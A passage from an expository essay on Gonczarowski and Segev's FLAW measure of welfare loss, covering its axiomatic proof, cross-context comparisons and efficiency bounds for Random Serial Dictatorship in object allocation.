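To connect the weights in different contexts, Gonczarowski and Segev first show that the names of alternatives don't matter, which they call neutrality. Anonymity covers only the names of people. Suppose two contexts differ only in the names of their alternatives. If we combine all the alternatives into one context, each has a twin that everyone finds equally good, so the twins have the same loss. Removing either set of twins doesn't change the losses of the other set, for the same reason that removing dominated alternatives doesn't. Corresponding alternatives therefore have the same loss in the two original contexts. Peitler and Schlag consider neutrality the most important requirement of impartiality after anonymity, and say they would have assumed it if their axioms had not implied it.

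The proof then uses what Gonczarowski and Segev call the canonical context. For n people, it has the alternatives 0, 1, …, n. Alternative 0 gives everyone a utility of 0, and each other alternative i gives person i a utility of 1 and everyone else 0. Moving from alternative 0 to alternative i raises only person i's utility, from 0 to 1, so that person's weight is exactly the amount by which the loss falls.

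Next, they merge the canonical context with any other context of the same size. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol must choose between F, G and H. In the table below, 0 is each person's worst outcome on the frontier and 1 is their best. The last column gives the FLAW of each alternative when all seven are available.

| Alternative | Ann | Bob | Carol | FLAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
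| G | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.033 |
| H | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.533 |

Removing F, G and H from the merged context leaves the canonical context. Everyone's best outcome is still worth 1 and their worst outcome on the frontier is still worth 0, so IIA requires the gap between alternatives 0 and 1 to be the same in both contexts. That gap is Ann's weight, so she has the same weight in both, and so do Bob and Carol.

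If we instead remove the four canonical alternatives, we are left with F, G and H. Each canonical alternative is dominated. For example, F is as good as alternative 1 for Ann and Carol and better for Bob. Removing the four therefore doesn't change the losses of F, G and H, so the weights from the canonical context also apply to the original choice.

The same argument works for every context, because no one's favourite outcome on the frontier is worse for another person than that person's own worst outcome there. The argument also explains why FLAW scales utilities from 0 to 1 over the frontier. No axiom requires rescaling, but IIA applies only if the canonical alternatives match each person's best and worst outcomes on the frontier.

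Peitler and Schlag's proof uses polar alternatives, each of which is best for one person and worst for all the others. They play a similar role to alternatives 1 to n, but are based on each person's worst alternative instead of their worst outcome on the frontier. Society is indifferent between all the polar alternatives, which is enough to make the weights equal and determine a ranking. But the polar menu has no counterpart to alternative 0, so it contains no gap that could serve as a unit. The gap between alternative 0 and the others provides that unit.

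### From equal weights to a single unit

The weights might still differ from person to person. We can rule this out by swapping Ann's and Bob's preferences in the canonical context, so that alternative 2 gives a utility of 1 to Ann instead of Bob. Under anonymity, the losses of alternatives 0 and 2 stay the same, so the gap between them does too. This gap was Bob's weight before the swap and is Ann's weight after it. Ann's weight is the same in every context with three people, so it must equal Bob's.

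So for each number of people n, there is a constant cₙ such that every loss equals cₙ times its FLAW. The first five axioms are enough to prove this, and it already allows comparisons between contexts with the same number of people.

The remaining step uses population-size stability to show that the constants are equal. To compare c₂ with c₃, we can form a group of six people from three copies of the canonical context for two people. In one copy, moving from alternative 0 to alternative 1 gives one of the two people their full range, which lowers FLAW by 1/2. Making the same move in all three copies gives three of the six people their full range, so FLAW again falls by 1/2. The axiom requires the loss to fall equally in both cases, so c₂/2 = c₆/2. We can also form the group from two copies of the canonical context for three people, which gives c₃/3 = c₆/3. Therefore c₂ = c₆ = c₃. The same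 argument with 2n people shows that cₙ = c₂ for every n, and this common value is the single constant in the theorem.

The proof relies on applying the axioms to contexts that may never arise. When a town assigns houses, for example, there may be no assignment that gives Ann her favourite house and everyone else the worst house they could get on the frontier. The merged context includes this outcome as an alternative anyway. Someone who accepts the axioms only for real housing problems could not use this proof, and other functions might then satisfy the axioms.

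### Dropping one axiom at a time

For each axiom, Gonczarowski and Segev give a function that violates it but satisfies the other five. One of these functions uses the radical of a number, which is the product of its distinct prime factors, so the radical of 3 is 3 and the radical of 4 is 2. The table applies the functions to Ann and Bob's choice between A, B and C. Where stated, the choice also includes D, which is worth −10 to Ann and 20 to Bob.

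| Axiom dropped | Function | Result for Ann and Bob | What we can no longer compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto monotonicity | Zero for every outcome | D is no worse than C | Better and worse outcomes |
| Anonymity | FLAW with each person's weight half that of the previous person on the list | A is best if Ann comes first, B if Bob does | Different people's gains |
| Expected inefficiency | Average squared shortfall from each person's best outcome, minus the lowest such average | A and B each have a loss of 0.295, but an even chance of them has 0.045 | Sizes of losses within a context |
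| IIA | FLAW times the radical of the number of alternatives | A's loss is 0.15 without D and 0.10 with it | Contexts with different alternatives |
| Population-size stability | FLAW times 2ⁿ | Choosing A has a loss of 0.2 in one town, but 0.8 in two identical towns combined | Contexts with different numbers of people |
| Feasibility | FLAW plus 1 | D's loss is about twice A's instead of 21 times | Ratios of losses |

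Some of these functions look strange because each must satisfy every axiom but one. Multiplying by the number of alternatives would violate IIA, but also population-size stability. Two copies of a context with three alternatives have nine combined alternatives, so the factor would rise from 3 to 9. The radical (the product of a number's distinct prime factors) is 3 in both cases. Similarly, halving the weight from one person to the next preserves each position's share when we copy a context. Ann and Bob have weights of 2/3 and 1/3. With two such towns, the four weights are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and the two people in Ann's position still have 8/15 + 2/15 = 2/3 together.

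The function with squared shortfalls is a serious alternative to FLAW. In Diamond's example of one kidney and two patients, it assigns a loss of 0 to tossing a coin and 0.25 to choosing a patient outright, whereas FLAW assigns 0 to both. Anyone who thinks the toss is better has a reason to reject expected inefficiency. Peitler and Schlag prove that the bargaining solutions of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky also conflict with the lottery axioms, because they select the coin toss but neither of its possible outcomes. Without expected inefficiency, however, there is no reason to use squares instead of cubes, so the loss values would no longer be unique.

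The functions for IIA, population-size stability and feasibility rank the outcomes in each context exactly as FLAW does. Gonczarowski and Segev conclude that determining a number is much more demanding than determining a ranking. But each example shows only one thing that its axiom excludes. Without feasibility, we could also add a different amount to the losses in each context, such as the number of alternatives, and then we could not compare losses between contexts. Without Pareto monotonicity, we could define loss as how far an outcome's average welfare exceeds the lowest in its context, which would give the worst alternative a loss of zero.

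### The choice of reference points

IIA also excludes much more than its example suggests. One version of FLAW scales utilities over all the alternatives, and so ranks outcomes as relative utilitarianism does. This version satisfies the other five axioms, so only IIA rules it out. IIA therefore determines part of FLAW's ranking as well as its unit.

Gonczarowski and Segev get that version by having IIA refer to each person's worst alternative instead of the point of minimal expectations, and their proof needs few changes. In the canonical context, everyone's worst alternative and worst frontier outcome are both worth 0, so the two versions of IIA lead to the same weights. The difference arises when we merge the canonical context with another. With D available, the original version matches Ann's 0 in the canonical context to B, her worst outcome on the frontier. The new version matches it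 to D, so the same weight covers 20 of Ann's points instead of 10.

This is a new derivation of relative utilitarianism that covers any number of people and alternatives. Peitler and Schlag need at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives because their proof uses extra alternatives that must come from a fixed set. Gonczarowski and Segev's axioms apply to every finite set of alternatives, so their proof can add as many as it needs.

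Both versions determine a single number, so they differ only in their reference points. The number of reference points IIA uses also matters. If IIA applied whenever the ideal point alone stayed the same, it would be stronger than the original, so by Theorem 1 only multiples of FLAW could satisfy it together with the other axioms. But FLAW violates it. Suppose we add B′, worth −10 to Ann and 40 to Bob, to A, B and C. B dominates B′, so A still has a loss of 0.05 and C a loss of 0. If we then remove B, Bob's best outcome is still worth 40, but Ann's worst outcome on the frontier falls from 0 to −10, and the gap between A and C grows from 0.05 to 0.15. No function therefore satisfies this stronger version and the other five axioms. If IIA instead applied only when the ideal point, the point of minimal expectations and the worst point all stayed the same, it would be weaker, and both FLAW and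 the function based on relative utilitarianism would satisfy it.

### Conventions and ethical judgements

The feasibility and population-size stability axioms mostly settle conventions, since we can undo their effects by adding back the best outcome's shortfall from the ideal point or multiplying by the number of people. The conventions still affect how we should read the numbers. If a town of 1,000 people has a FLAW of 0.10 and a city of 100,000 has a FLAW of 0.05, the town has done worse per person, but the city has lost 50 times as much in total. A government deciding which to help first would probably want to know the total.

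Pareto monotonicity and expected inefficiency are ethical judgements. As the fruit and kidney examples showed, they rule out a measure that considers whether people succeed or fail together, or whether they have fair chances. This suits a measure of total loss, but many people would want a measure of social welfare to take both into account.

Anonymity and IIA together determine how much one person's gain counts against another's. Anonymity is hard to dispute in the canonical context, where each person has one favourite alternative and is indifferent between all the others, so nothing in their preferences distinguishes them. IIA extends the resulting equal weights to every other context, including those where people's preferences differ in many ways. It also specifies which two points must stay the same, and therefore which part of each person's scale gets the equal weight. This is why two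 of Bob's points count the same as one of Ann's, and it makes IIA the most consequential of the six axioms.

Peitler and Schlag describe their two rules as explicit normative judgements about what may matter. They think the rule that normalizes over the menu suits bargaining, where a fair compromise depends on what the parties can achieve. For public policy, they prefer the rule that normalizes over all possible alternatives. Policymakers often face a series of yes-or-no decisions, and a ranking that doesn't depend on the menu keeps these decisions consistent.

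FLAW doesn't guarantee this consistency, although Gonczarowski and Segev intend it for policy discussions. In the earlier example of three voters, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With only two policies available, FLAW ranks the majority's choice first and gives the other policy a loss of 1/3. A government that considered the policies two at a time could therefore keep replacing one with another and reduce the measured loss at every step. This can't happen if all three policies belong to one context, because FLAW then gives each a single number. An analyst therefore has to decide which policies to include in the context.

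## What does it mean to compare the number between contexts?

Once an analyst has decided which alternatives belong to each context, Theorem 1 lets them say that one town's choice of bridge lost a fifth as much as another town's choice of school. The meaning of this comparison is not obvious, because the two losses are not amounts of any one thing, such as time or money. Gonczarowski and Segev interpret only ratios between losses, because multiplying every loss by 10 would turn a loss of 0.05 into 0.5 and still satisfy the axioms. They translate each ratio into a claim that society is indifferent between two lotteries.

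### Ratios within one context

For Ann and Bob, A has a loss of 0.05 and D has a loss of 1.05, so A is 1/21 as inefficient as D. C has no loss, so a lottery with a 1/21 chance of D and a 20/21 chance of C has an average loss of 0.05, and society is indifferent between this lottery and A. The same kind of gamble measured how much the traveller liked Bangkok, but here the preferences are society's.

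This translation requires the smaller loss to come first, because a probability cannot exceed 1. It also mixes C and D in one lottery and compares the result with A alone, which is awkward when the two alternatives come from different contexts. Gonczarowski and Segev therefore mix a little of C into both sides. Society is then indifferent between these two lotteries:

- a 21/22 chance of A and a 1/22 chance of C
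- a 21/22 chance of C and a 1/22 chance of D

Switching from the top lottery to the bottom one improves the outcome from A to C in 21 cases out of 22 and worsens it from C to D in the remaining case. The two changes cancel out, so a move from C to D is 21 times as bad as a move from C to A. The paper calls this a nonmonetary compensating differential. A compensating differential is usually the extra pay that makes up for an unpleasant job, but here a change in outcomes provides the compensation.

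Suppose that x has α times the loss of y. Society is then indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives x with probability 1/(1 + α) and the best alternative otherwise. The second gives the best alternative with probability 1/(1 + α) and y otherwise. This holds for any α, including values above 1.

### Two towns in one context

Dan and Eve live in another town and must choose between three new alternatives, again labelled F, G and H. On the scale from worst to best frontier outcome, their utilities are:

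| Alternative | Dan | Eve | Average | FLAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| H | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0 |

If Dan and Eve's town chooses F, with a loss of 0.25, and Ann and Bob's town chooses A, with a loss of 0.05, then A is a fifth as inefficient as F. To express this ratio in terms of preferences, we need lotteries that include alternatives from both towns, and nobody has preferences over those.

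Gonczarowski and Segev compare contexts by merging them. They call two contexts compatible if the contexts have the same number of people, share no alternatives, and can be combined into one larger context containing all their alternatives. The larger context must keep each person's preferences over the original alternatives unchanged, and it must have the same ideal point and the same point of minimal expectations as each original.

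The merged context here has two people. One has Ann's preferences over A, B, C and D and Dan's preferences over F, G and H, and the other combines Bob and Eve in the same way. The reference points must coincide, so the first person finds Ann's favourite, A, exactly as good as Dan's favourite, F, and Ann's worst frontier outcome, B, exactly as good as Dan's worst, G. The other comparisons follow from these two. For example, H is worth 0.8 to this person, more than C (0.6) and less than A.

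H is the best alternative in the merged context, so A's loss rises to 0.25 and C's to 0.20. The gap between them is still 0.05, however, and the gap between F and H is still 0.25. With α = 1/5, society should be indifferent between a 5/6 chance of A with a 1/6 chance of H, and a 5/6 chance of C with a 1/6 chance of F. The averages are:

- 5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.75 ≈ 0.5417
- 5/6 × 0.55 + 1/6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5417

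A move from H to F is therefore as bad as five moves from C to A.

Neither person is indifferent between the two lotteries. The first has an expected utility of about 0.97 under the A and H lottery and 0.67 under the other, while the second has 0.12 and 0.42. One person's loss of 0.3 offsets the other's gain of 0.3 only because society gives everyone's range on the frontier the same weight. If the second person's range counted twice as much as the first's, B would be the best choice in Ann and Bob's town. A would then have a loss of 1/3 and F 0.4, so A would be five sixths as inefficient as F, rather than one fifth.

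### Incompatible contexts and groups of different sizes

Any two contexts with two people each are compatible if they have no alternatives in common. In each context, each person's worst frontier outcome is the other's favourite, so one outcome is worth 1 and 0 to the two people and another is worth 0 and 1. These outcomes match when the contexts merge.

With three people, this can fail. Suppose one group chooses between K and L, and another between M and N:

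| Context | Alternative | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | FLAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | K | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One | L | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Two | M | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | N | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

If we merge these contexts, M dominates L and K dominates N. Only K, M and their mixtures remain on the frontier, and person 1 likes them all equally. The worst frontier outcome for person 1 rises from 0 to 1, so the contexts are incompatible. Pairing the people differently would help here, since each group has two people who agree and one who disagrees, but the general method does not depend on finding a convenient pairing.

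Instead, Gonczarowski and Segev construct a third context that is compatible with both. Like the canonical context in their proof, it has one alternative for each person that is worth 1 to that person and 0 to the others. It also has a bad alternative, whose value to everybody is minus the largest loss in either original context, or −1/3 in this example. The canonical context does not always work, because its largest loss with n people is only 1/n, too small to match a loss like D's.

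In the third context, the bad alternative has a loss of 2/3, and the other three have no loss. A lottery with an even chance of the bad alternative and one of the others therefore has a loss of 1/3. When we merge the third context with the first group's, choosing this lottery instead of the best alternative is exactly as bad as choosing L instead of K. When we merge it with the second group's, it is exactly as bad as choosing N instead of M. L and N are therefore equally bad choices.

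One intermediate context is always enough to compare two losses from different contexts. If the losses differ, one of the two comparisons gives the whole ratio and the other is between equal losses, so we never have to multiply ratios along a chain of contexts.

To compare groups of different sizes, we first copy the contexts until the populations match. Three copies of Ann and Bob's context have six people, as do two copies of the context with K and L. The three copies of Ann and Bob's context together have 64 alternatives, one for each combination of choices in the three towns. Choosing A in all three still has a loss of 0.05, and choosing L in both copies of the other context still has a loss of 1/3. The ratio of these losses is 0.15, and we can now interpret it as before. The ratio is the same for any numbers of copies that make the populations equal.

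L is the option that two out of three people oppose when there are only two options. The loss from choosing A instead of C is therefore 0.15 times the loss from overruling a two-to-one majority.

### How much the interpretation settles

The people in the merged contexts are fictional, since Ann may have no opinion about Dan's town. We can reach the same ratio without fictional people by treating the two towns as one context with four people, each of whom cares only about their own town. The alternatives are pairs, such as A in Ann and Bob's town with H in Dan and Eve's. The FLAW of a pair is the average of the two towns' losses, which is 0.025 for A with H and 0.125 for C with F. Society is indifferent between A with H for certain and a lottery with a 1/5 chance of C with F and a 4/5 chance of C with H. A government responsible for both towns could well have to choose between a small mistake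 in one town and a 20 percent risk of a larger mistake in the other.

However, society's indifference between the two options is derived from FLAW, not observed, so it cannot be evidence that FLAW is right. Officials can prefer one of the options without making an arithmetic mistake, but they must reject at least one of the axioms.

IIA is an obvious candidate, because the definition of compatible contexts repeats its two conditions. As Gonczarowski and Segev note, the same interpretation works for their other number, which ranks outcomes as relative utilitarianism does. We only have to replace the point of minimal expectations in the definition with the worst point. By that number, A has a loss of 0.25, because D now sets Ann's zero and B is the best alternative. F's loss is also 0.25, because no alternative in Dan and Eve's town is worse for anyone than their worst frontier outcome. Choosing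 A is then as bad as choosing F, not a fifth as bad. This means that society is indifferent between an even chance of A or H and an even chance of B or F. The interpretation shows what each number implies, but it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### A small loss in a bad situation

Suppose Dan and Eve are stranded at sea with very little water. F gives all the water to Dan, G gives it all to Eve, and H divides it between them. They choose H, so their loss is zero, although both may die. Now suppose two heirs dividing a fortune have the same pattern of preferences. They give everything to one heir, so their loss is 0.25.

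The heirs have done worse than the sailors relative to what each pair could have achieved, but either sailor would change places with either heir. Two contexts with the same pattern of preferences have the same FLAW numbers, whether the stakes are life and death or a slightly larger inheritance. FLAW therefore cannot show which group is better off, which is the question Fleurbaey and Tadenuma's theory addresses.

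Losses can also change when nobody's situation does. Removing C from Ann and Bob's options lowered every other loss, although life under A, B and D stayed the same. A country whose loss falls from one year to the next may have made better choices, or it may have fewer good options. Anyone who uses FLAW to judge a government's record should therefore check whether the set of options has changed, especially if the government decides what counts as an option.

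### Does a welfare number need a stated unit?

The sailors and the heirs illustrate an older problem in social choice theory. In 1977 Sen pointed out that doubling everyone's utilities can represent either a real improvement for everybody or a unit of measurement half as large. Many theories require society's ranking to stay the same when all utilities double, which is reasonable for a change of unit but restrictive for a real change.

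In *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, Morreau and Weymark (2016) illustrate the problem with two people and two alternatives, x and y. If everyone reaches a minimum welfare level of 25 on the original scale under both alternatives, society chooses the one with the higher total welfare. Otherwise, it chooses the one whose worst-off person has more welfare.

| Situation | x | y | Society prefers |
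|---|---|---|---|
| Original welfare, original unit | 40 and 70 | 50 and 50 | x |
| Half the welfare, original unit | 20 and 35 | 25 and 25 | y |
| Half the welfare, unit half as large | 40 and 70 | 50 and 50 | y |

The rule is sensible, but the numbers in the first and last rows are identical, so a theory that uses only the numbers must rank x and y the same way in both. Morreau and Weymark conclude that a utility without a scale is as incomplete as a length without a unit. In their framework, each person's utility function comes with a scale, which includes an interpretation of the numbers. With the smaller unit, the minimum level is 50, so society can prefer x in the first row and y in the last.

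Neither kind of change affects FLAW, so it cannot confuse the two. It starts from preferences, which have no unit. When x and y are the only alternatives, both have a loss of zero in all three rows, because one person prefers x and the other prefers y. Halving everybody's welfare makes no difference unless it also changes how people rank lotteries.

To interpret a single loss, we still need a unit, which FLAW's formula provides. A loss of 1 means that people fall short of the best outcome by an average of one full range on the frontier.

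#### Comparing without numbers

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) doubts that attaching scales to utilities solves the problem. Teachers can define a grade by describing the work that deserves it, but it is less clear what would define a number for well-being. Morreau and Weymark's scales also rank utilities without measuring the differences between them. Nebel therefore drops utilities and works directly with values, meaning how good an alternative is for a person.

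The distance between two of a person's values is an interval. Suppose we can compare the sizes of intervals, divide any interval in half, and find an equal interval starting from any other value. We can then work out how many times one interval fits into another, much as we can measure a table with a stick. This number doesn't depend on a choice of unit. In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel studies the stronger assumption that welfare itself can be combined in this additive way, which is the standard way to construct a ratio scale.

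One rule in *Ethics without numbers* selects a special interval for each person, divides that person's gain or loss by it, and adds up the results for everyone. Nebel argues that this involves no comparison of one person's well-being with another's, because each ratio is between two intervals for the same person. Similarly, we can single out the boiling point of water and the mass of the standard kilogram, and note which objects are above either mark, without comparing temperatures with masses.

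FLAW has the same structure. Each person's special interval is their range on the frontier, and their preferences over lotteries reveal what fraction of it they gain or lose.

The special intervals are fixed in Nebel's rule but depend on the context in FLAW. If all the differences in Ann's well-being really doubled, her gains would count twice as much under Nebel's rule but the same as before under FLAW, because her range would double too. Removing B changes FLAW's ranking of A and C but not the ranking under Nebel's rule, which satisfies a pairwise form of IIA.

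A defender of FLAW can point out that we could never detect a change that doubled every difference in Ann's well-being, since the ratios between those differences would stay the same. Nebel replies that the correct social ranking may depend on facts we cannot know, and that two situations can differ even if nobody can tell them apart. But Nebel accepts that, other things being equal, a theory without undetectable facts is preferable. This concession matters more for a measure that relies only on preferences, because preferences could not provide evidence of such a change.

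## What can be proved with such a number?

Roughgarden and Tardos could prove their 4/3 bound on selfish driving because they measured every driver's loss in minutes. Gonczarowski and Segev want guarantees of this kind that rely only on people's preferences over the same alternatives, and they test FLAW on a problem where a common unit is especially hard to find. In this problem, n people must divide n objects, one each, and nobody may pay for a better one. Colleges allocate rooms this way, and governments allocate housing and school places. Each possible matching of people with objects is an alternative, so with four people there are 24. People care only about the object they get and are never indifferent between two objects.

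### Drawing lots for the right to choose

A common solution is Random Serial Dictatorship, also called Random Priority. People draw lots for places in a queue, and each in turn takes their favourite among the remaining objects. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because a person's report only determines which of the remaining objects they get. The final matching is always Pareto efficient, since the first person has their favourite, the second could do better only at the first person's expense, and so on.

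The lottery as a whole can still be inefficient before anyone draws lots, as in this example adapted from *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang, 2014). Ann, Bob and Carol all rank three objects in the order X, Y, Z, but Ann likes Y nearly as much as X.

| Person | X | Y | Z | Expected utility, random queue | Expected utility, Y to Ann and a coin toss for X |
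|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Carol | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

With a random queue, each person has a one-in-three chance of each object. If Ann takes Y while Bob and Carol toss a coin for X, all three expect to do better. Economists therefore say that Random Serial Dictatorship is efficient ex post (after the draw) but not ex ante (before it). All six matchings lie on the Pareto frontier, but a lottery that gives each an equal chance does not, just as an even chance of A or B was worse than C.

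FLAW measures the size of this failure. Since all the matchings are on the frontier, the utilities in the table are already on FLAW's scale. The best matchings have a total utility of 1.9 and the random queue has an expected total of about 1.37, so the loss is about 0.18 per person.

### The worst case over all problems

A mechanism is a procedure that turns people's reports into a matching or a lottery over matchings. Gonczarowski and Segev define its robust FLAW as the worst FLAW of its outcome over all object allocation problems of every size, when everyone reports truthfully. They prove two bounds for mechanisms that use only people's rankings of the objects. (They call these mechanisms "ordinal", in the narrower sense of the word.)

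- For any number of people n, every such mechanism has a FLAW of at least 1/2 − 1/n in some problem, or arbitrarily close to it.
- Random Serial Dictatorship never has a FLAW above ln 2, which is about 0.693.

As n grows, the first bound approaches 0.5, and 0.5/0.693 is about 0.72. So no mechanism that uses only rankings can bring the worst case below about 72 percent of Random Serial Dictatorship's.

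Stating this result requires comparing losses across contexts, because the worst case is a maximum over problems with different people and different numbers of objects. If we divided every loss by the number of alternatives, we would divide by 6 for three people and by more than 3.6 million for ten, so the worst case would almost never come from a large group. The 72 percent figure is also meaningful only if the zero of the loss scale is fixed. Adding 1 to every loss would change the bounds to 1.5 and 1.693 and raise the ratio to 89 percent.

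### What rankings cannot reveal

The first bound comes from a group whose members rank the objects identically but differ in how much they care. For four people, the frontier-normalized utilities approach these values as the small differences needed to avoid ties shrink to zero:

| Person | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
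| Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Carol | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Dan | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.50 |

Dan's original utilities are 1, 1 − ε, 1 − 2ε and 1 − 3ε for some tiny ε, so he is close to indifferent between the objects on that scale. Normalization stretches these utilities to span the range from 0 to 1.

A mechanism that uses only rankings cannot distinguish the four people. If it treats them alike, each person gets each object with probability 1/4, and the expected total is 2. Giving object 1 to Ann, 2 to Bob, 3 to Carol and 4 to Dan gives a total of 3, so the loss is 1/4 per person. With n people, the expected total is n/2 and the best total is n − 1, so the loss per person is 1/2 − 1/n.

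A mechanism that doesn't treat people alike can do well by luck. If people choose in alphabetical order, they reach the best matching. But suppose Ann has Dan's preferences, Bob has Ann's, Carol has Bob's and Dan has Carol's. Ann now takes object 1, and the others get objects worth nothing to them, so the total is 1 and the loss is 0.5. Averaged over all the ways of assigning these four sets of preferences to the four people, the loss is 0.25 for any mechanism that uses only rankings, so it must be at least 0.25 for at least one assignment. In large groups, a fixed queue is much worse than a random one, because its loss in the same kind of example with n people is 1 − 2/n, which approaches the highest loss any efficient matching can have.

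For small groups, the formula is not the best possible. It gives 0.167 for three people, but the example with X, Y and Z has a loss of 0.18. That loss rises to 0.22 as Ann's utility for Y approaches 1 and the others' approaches 0.

### Why a random queue loses at most ln 2

The proof of the upper bound adapts an argument by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, who assumed that everybody's utility runs from 0 for their worst object to 1 for their best. They proved that the expected total under Random Serial Dictatorship is at least c/√n times the best total, for some constant c, and that no mechanism that uses only rankings can guarantee a fraction that shrinks more slowly as n grows. Gonczarowski and Segev had to replace the assumed scale with the frontier, and the ratio with a difference.

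They deal with the scale first. Some objects may be so bad for Ann that she never gets them in an efficient matching, and her utilities for these are negative on FLAW's scale. We can squeeze these negative utilities into a tiny interval starting at 0 and shift her other utilities up slightly to make room. Her ranking stays the same, so the random queue produces the same lottery, and the loss hardly changes because she never receives these objects. Every problem on FLAW's scale thus has a near-copy on the scale from 0 to 1, so a bound for the 0-to-1 scale also holds for FLAW's.

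Next, they show that the worst cases involve only utilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose we move all of Ann's intermediate utilities up or down together without changing her ranking. The lottery stays the same, and the gap between its total and that of the originally best matching changes at a constant rate, so at least one of the two directions does not reduce the gap. Repeating this for everyone gives a problem in which every utility is close to 0 or 1.

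The final step is to count satisfied people. Suppose the best matching satisfies k of the n people, and call one of these k "safe" while they are still in the queue and their object from that matching is still available. A safe person whose turn comes is sure to get a satisfying object. Each turn removes at most two people from the safe group, the person choosing and the person whose object they take. After l turns, at least k − 2l of the n − l people left are safe, so the next one to choose is satisfied with probability at least (k − 2l)/(n − l).

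With four people who could all be satisfied, these probabilities are 1, 2/3 and then 0. The expected number of satisfied people is at least 5/3, and the loss is at most 7/12, or about 0.58 per person. In large groups, the bound is weakest when k = n. The share of people satisfied is then at least

∫₀^½ (1 − 2x)/(1 − x) dx = 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.307,

where x is the fraction of the queue that has already chosen. The loss per person is therefore at most ln 2.

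Gonczarowski and Segev describe Random Serial Dictatorship as approximately efficient, which is true relative to other mechanisms that use only rankings. But a loss of 0.693 is not small on a scale where no efficient matching can lose more than 1. The true worst case is between 0.5 and 0.693. If it is 0.5, no mechanism that uses only rankings has a better worst case. The count above is pessimistic because it assumes that every turn reduces the number of safe people by two, but Gonczarowski and Segev leave tighter bounds as an open problem.

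Both bounds in the 72 percent result hold for FLAW and for the other number, which ranks outcomes as relative utilitarianism does. The proof of the upper bound uses the scale from 0 to 1 over all objects, which is the other number's scale. In the lower-bound example, everyone ranks the objects identically, so all matchings are efficient and the two scales are the same.

The result depends on limiting the comparison to mechanisms that use only rankings. A mechanism that also used preferences over lotteries could reveal that Ann hardly minds getting Y instead of X. For three people, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found a truthful mechanism that uses such preferences and always achieves at least 69.9 percent of the best total on the scale from 0 to 1, while no mechanism that uses only rankings can guarantee more than two thirds. They also proved that in a large group of n people, truthful mechanisms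 of either sort can guarantee only a share of the best total on the order of 1/√n. Gonczarowski and Segev prove no corresponding limit for FLAW.

### Ratios and differences

The same result can look bad as a ratio and mild as a difference. Suppose 10,000 people rank 10,000 objects identically, and 9,900 of them value only the first object. Of the remaining 100, one values only the first object, another values the first two equally, and so on up to one who values the first 100 equally. This simplifies the example Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use to prove their limit for rankings. The best matching satisfies 100 people, and the random queue satisfies about 1.5 on average. That is 1.5 percent of the best total, but the difference is about 98.5 people, or roughly 1 percent of the population.

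The FLAW is only about 0.01, because most people get nothing they value even in the best matching. In a large version of the example with Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan, the random queue achieves about half of the best total, but the FLAW is almost 0.5. The first problem therefore looks far worse than the second when judged by the ratio, and far better when judged by the FLAW. The ratio is more informative about the share of the attainable benefit that a group received, while the FLAW measures how much the average member lost.

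The ratio bounds are also less precise. The proofs show that Random Serial Dictatorship guarantees at least 1/(20√n) of the best total, and that no mechanism using only rankings guarantees more than 20/√n. These bounds differ by a factor of 400, whereas the corresponding bounds for FLAW differ by 28 percent.

#### The price of anarchy with assumed scales

The bounds so far assume truthful reports, which are an equilibrium under Random Serial Dictatorship. To cover other equilibria and other mechanisms, computer scientists use the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the best total to the total in the worst equilibrium. *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2015) studies this ratio for Random Serial Dictatorship and Probabilistic Serial. Under Probabilistic Serial, people "eat" shares of their favourite available object at equal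 speed, and each person's share of an object becomes their probability of receiving it. The ratio grows in proportion to √n for both mechanisms, and there is no mechanism for which it grows more slowly, even if people report their utilities.

This analysis starts from vNM preferences but also needs a scale for utilities. Christodoulou and colleagues note that without one, no mechanism has a useful bound. Their main results assume that each person's utilities are nonnegative and add up to 1 over all objects, which they compare to giving everybody the same amount of play money to spend on objects.

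The assumption contains more information than preferences do. If Ann thinks Y is exactly halfway between X and Z, her utilities could be 2/3, 1/3 and 0, or 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Both lists add up to 1 and rank every lottery the same way, but Z is worthless to her in the first and worth a third as much as X in the second. Setting the utility of the worst object to 0 rules out the second list, but that is another assumption. The invariant price of anarchy of Shilov and colleagues also removes the ambiguity, but it needs a baseline for each person.

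Another approach sets a zero for each person's utility but uses no common unit. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (2025) discusses how many times higher everyone's utility could be under some other allocation. For Probabilistic Serial, this factor grows in proportion to ln n in some problems. Doubling all of one person's utilities does not affect the factor, but moving that person's zero does. Like Debreu's coefficient, this measure does not penalize an outcome on the Pareto frontier, however unequal it is.

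### Distortion in voting

Voting theorists use a similar ratio to measure how much welfare can be lost when a voting rule uses only voters' rankings of the candidates. The distortion of a voting rule is the highest ratio of the best total utility to the expected total under the rule, over all utilities consistent with the rankings. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) reports that when each voter's utilities add up to 1, the lowest possible distortion grows in proportion to m² for rules that don't use randomness and to √m for rules that do, where m is the number of candidates.

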